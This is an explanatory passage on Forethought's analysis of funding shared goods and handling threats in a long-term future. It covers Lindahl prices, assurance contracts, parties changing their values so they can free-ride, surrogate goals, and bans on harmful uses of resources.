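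Forethought considers a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person cares a thousand times more about their own simulations than about an equal amount of the shared good, and not at all about other people's simulations. If each decides alone, nobody produces any of the shared good. If they all agree to switch, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

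Equal budgets don't solve this problem. In Forethought's more detailed example, ten billion people have $10,000 each, and they care five billion times more about their own simulations than about the shared good. Acting alone, each spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on simulations. If they cooperated, each would spend $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good, and each person's utility would rise from 260 to 505. But a person who kept buying simulations while everyone else paid for the shared good would have a utility of 755.

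An equal division can even reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and each person's utility is √x + 0.1√g, where x is what they spend on themselves and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. A single owner of all the resources would spend 99 units on the shared good, because extra private spending adds less and less to one person's utility. A hundred equal owners would spend only one unit in total if they acted separately, but 5,000 if they coordinated.

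The answer depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to set aside a fixed fraction of their income for good causes, however much good a donation does. Forethought points out that coordination wouldn't lead such people to give more.

### Paying according to concern

Economists' theoretical remedy for underfunding is to charge each party its own price for the shared good, with a higher price per unit for parties that want it more. The designer sets the prices so that every party wants to buy the same total amount and the prices together cover the cost. These are called Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl.

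Suppose a hundred parties have 100 tokens each, and a unit of the shared good costs one token. Each party's utility is √(x × g), where x is the number of tokens it keeps for itself and g is the number of units of the shared good, so it wants to keep half its budget and spend half on the shared good. If all are honest, each pays a hundredth of a token per unit and spends 50 tokens, and together they buy 5,000 units. But if one party claims not to care about the good, its price is zero. It keeps all 100 tokens and still enjoys the 4,950 units the others buy, which raises its true utility by 41%.

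| Number of parties | Units if all are honest | Gain for one party that understates its concern | Units if all understate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 6% | 67 |
| 10 | 500 | 34% | 91 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 41% | 99 |

The last column shows the result when each party makes the claim that is best for it, given everyone else's claims. In this example, the parties buy exactly what they would have bought separately without personalised prices. With private goods, a liar's gain usually shrinks as more parties join, but here it grows, because each party's own payment has less effect on how much of the good there is.

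A party that really stops caring about a shared good loses as little as one that lies about it, and it takes less risk than B did in the galaxy market. After its values changed, B might have sold its far galaxies for too little. But nobody can sell their part of a shared good, because it exists for everyone, so the party still gets the full benefit by its original values.

Voluntary contracts have the same weakness. Under an assurance contract, people promise to contribute only if enough others do too. If the contract needs everyone's signature, one stubborn or careless person can stop it. If it needs 90%, each person may hope to be among the 10% who don't contribute. Forethought modelled a thousand people who can each pay $1 and who value each dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If the contract goes through, each signatory gains $9 for their dollar, but it succeeds only about a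 third of the time. With a hundred million people who each stand to gain $900 for a dollar but value each dollar spent on the good far less, it would almost never succeed.

Even if a designer knew everyone's values and could offer a contract that exactly the right people would sign, the deal could collapse. Forethought argues that everyone who cares about the good would have a reason to modify themselves in advance so that they stopped caring about it. The designer would then leave them out, and the others would pay for something that the modified people had originally wanted.

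The designer could respond by promising to offer the deal to everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel it if any of them refused. A party that had modified itself would then refuse and lose the good, which is bad by its original values. Like bargaining with people's original values, this requires a reliable record of what everyone used to want. The designer also has to make the promise before parties modify themselves, so designers and contributors would race to commit first.

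Forethought doubts that any voluntary scheme can solve the problem, although it has looked less at schemes with several rounds. It currently prefers a government that taxes people and spends the money on shared goods. If the tax doesn't depend on people's values, nobody can pay less by changing their values. But someone still has to decide what to fund, and a vote can leave a minority paying for goods it doesn't want. The most popular goods may also benefit only some people. In one of Forethought's examples, a billion people care a hundred times more about their own nation than about a good shared by all ten billion people, so they gain ten times more by funding their nation together than by joining everyone else to fund the shared good.

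### Threats

A party can also use its share to harm something another party cares about, then ask for payment to stop. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, written for MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), weighs this danger against the gains from moral trade.

Those gains could be enormous when groups want different things. One group might want an ordinary human utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't care where it is. If the second group takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful when every group always wants more resources and has its own best use for them. They think two such groups could still gain if one use served both, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise, but they expect this to be rare.

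The essay illustrates how a threat works with Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

Alice may have trouble convincing Bob that she will mistreat the animals if he doesn't pay her. Suppose the effort would be as bad for her as losing 1, and the mistreatment would be as bad for Bob as losing 10. If he refused to pay, she would only hurt herself by going ahead. But if she came to enjoy cruelty, so that going ahead was worth 2 to her after the effort, Bob would pay between 2 and 10 to prevent it. If they split the gain equally, he would pay 6, and Alice would be 6 richer by her original values without having harmed any animals. Inspecting her mind wouldn't help Bob,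 because she would really enjoy cruelty.

Bob could refuse all such demands. If Alice knew this beforehand, she would have no reason to change her values. If she had already changed them, the animals would suffer, and she would lose 1 by her original values. Bob could also make himself stop caring about animals. Alice would then gain nothing by cruelty if she were only pretending to enjoy it, but if she really enjoyed it she would go ahead, which is the worst outcome by Bob's original values.

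The Center on Long-Term Risk designed its surrogate goals for threats like these. If Bob built a successor with such a goal, Alice would do better to threaten that harmless goal than to threaten the animals. However, people may demand more if they expect carried-out threats to be harmless. The group wants agents to adopt surrogate goals only in ways that don't raise anyone's demands, but it is still working out the exact condition. It also says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Bob's new goal would come too late if Alice already enjoyed mistreating animals.

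An equal share limits the resources Alice can devote to cruelty, but some harms require few. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources. If that 1% does as much harm as it could have done good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If harms weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the 1% outweighs all the good that the other 99% can do. The 1% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of how common threats would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public writing on the subject exists, partly because learning about it can make threats more likely.

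### Limiting what owners may do

A designer could exclude harmful uses from everyone's share. If no owner may mistreat animals, and someone can enforce this (perhaps with guards on every probe), Alice can't credibly threaten to do it. Today's laws already work this way to some extent, because threatening a crime is often itself a crime. But the legal threshold for blackmail is high. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad in a way that distresses her. They suspect that it is very hard to draw an objective line between threats and ordinary requests, and they are unsure whether groups with different values would agree on a law against destructive threats and keep it.

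A ban differs from a veto because nobody can sell an exemption. If B's new aversion led to a ban on A's use, A would lose 10, but B would receive no payment, so it would usually gain nothing by its original values.

However, B can gain if a ban lowers the price of something it wants. Suppose that in the galaxy market, A wants its near galaxies for only one purpose, and B persuades the designer to ban that purpose. A then has no use for any galaxy, and B can buy all 200 with its 100 tokens. B gets 100% of what it wants instead of 50%, with the same budget. So if the list of bans grows whenever enough parties object, parties have a reason to develop objections to their rivals' plans.

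The designer could avoid this by fixing the list in advance and defining each forbidden act by facts that an outsider can check, not by who dislikes it. It is still difficult to decide what goes on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority may ban things that it hardly values but a minority values highly. Their example is MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries forbid people to distribute, although they are arguably not very harmful to society.

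A list of forbidden acts also can't stop Alice from threatening to withhold something good. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about this, because at the same cost to herself she can usually put more pressure on Bob by causing a specific harm. But people today have far fewer legal remedies against threats to withhold a good than against threats to cause harm. It can also be hard to tell whether Alice is making a threat. Suppose she asks Bob to pay for a forest that he would love to see. This is a fair trade if she wouldn't otherwise have planted it, but if she was going to plant it anyway, Bob gets nothing for his money. He may have no way to find out which is true.
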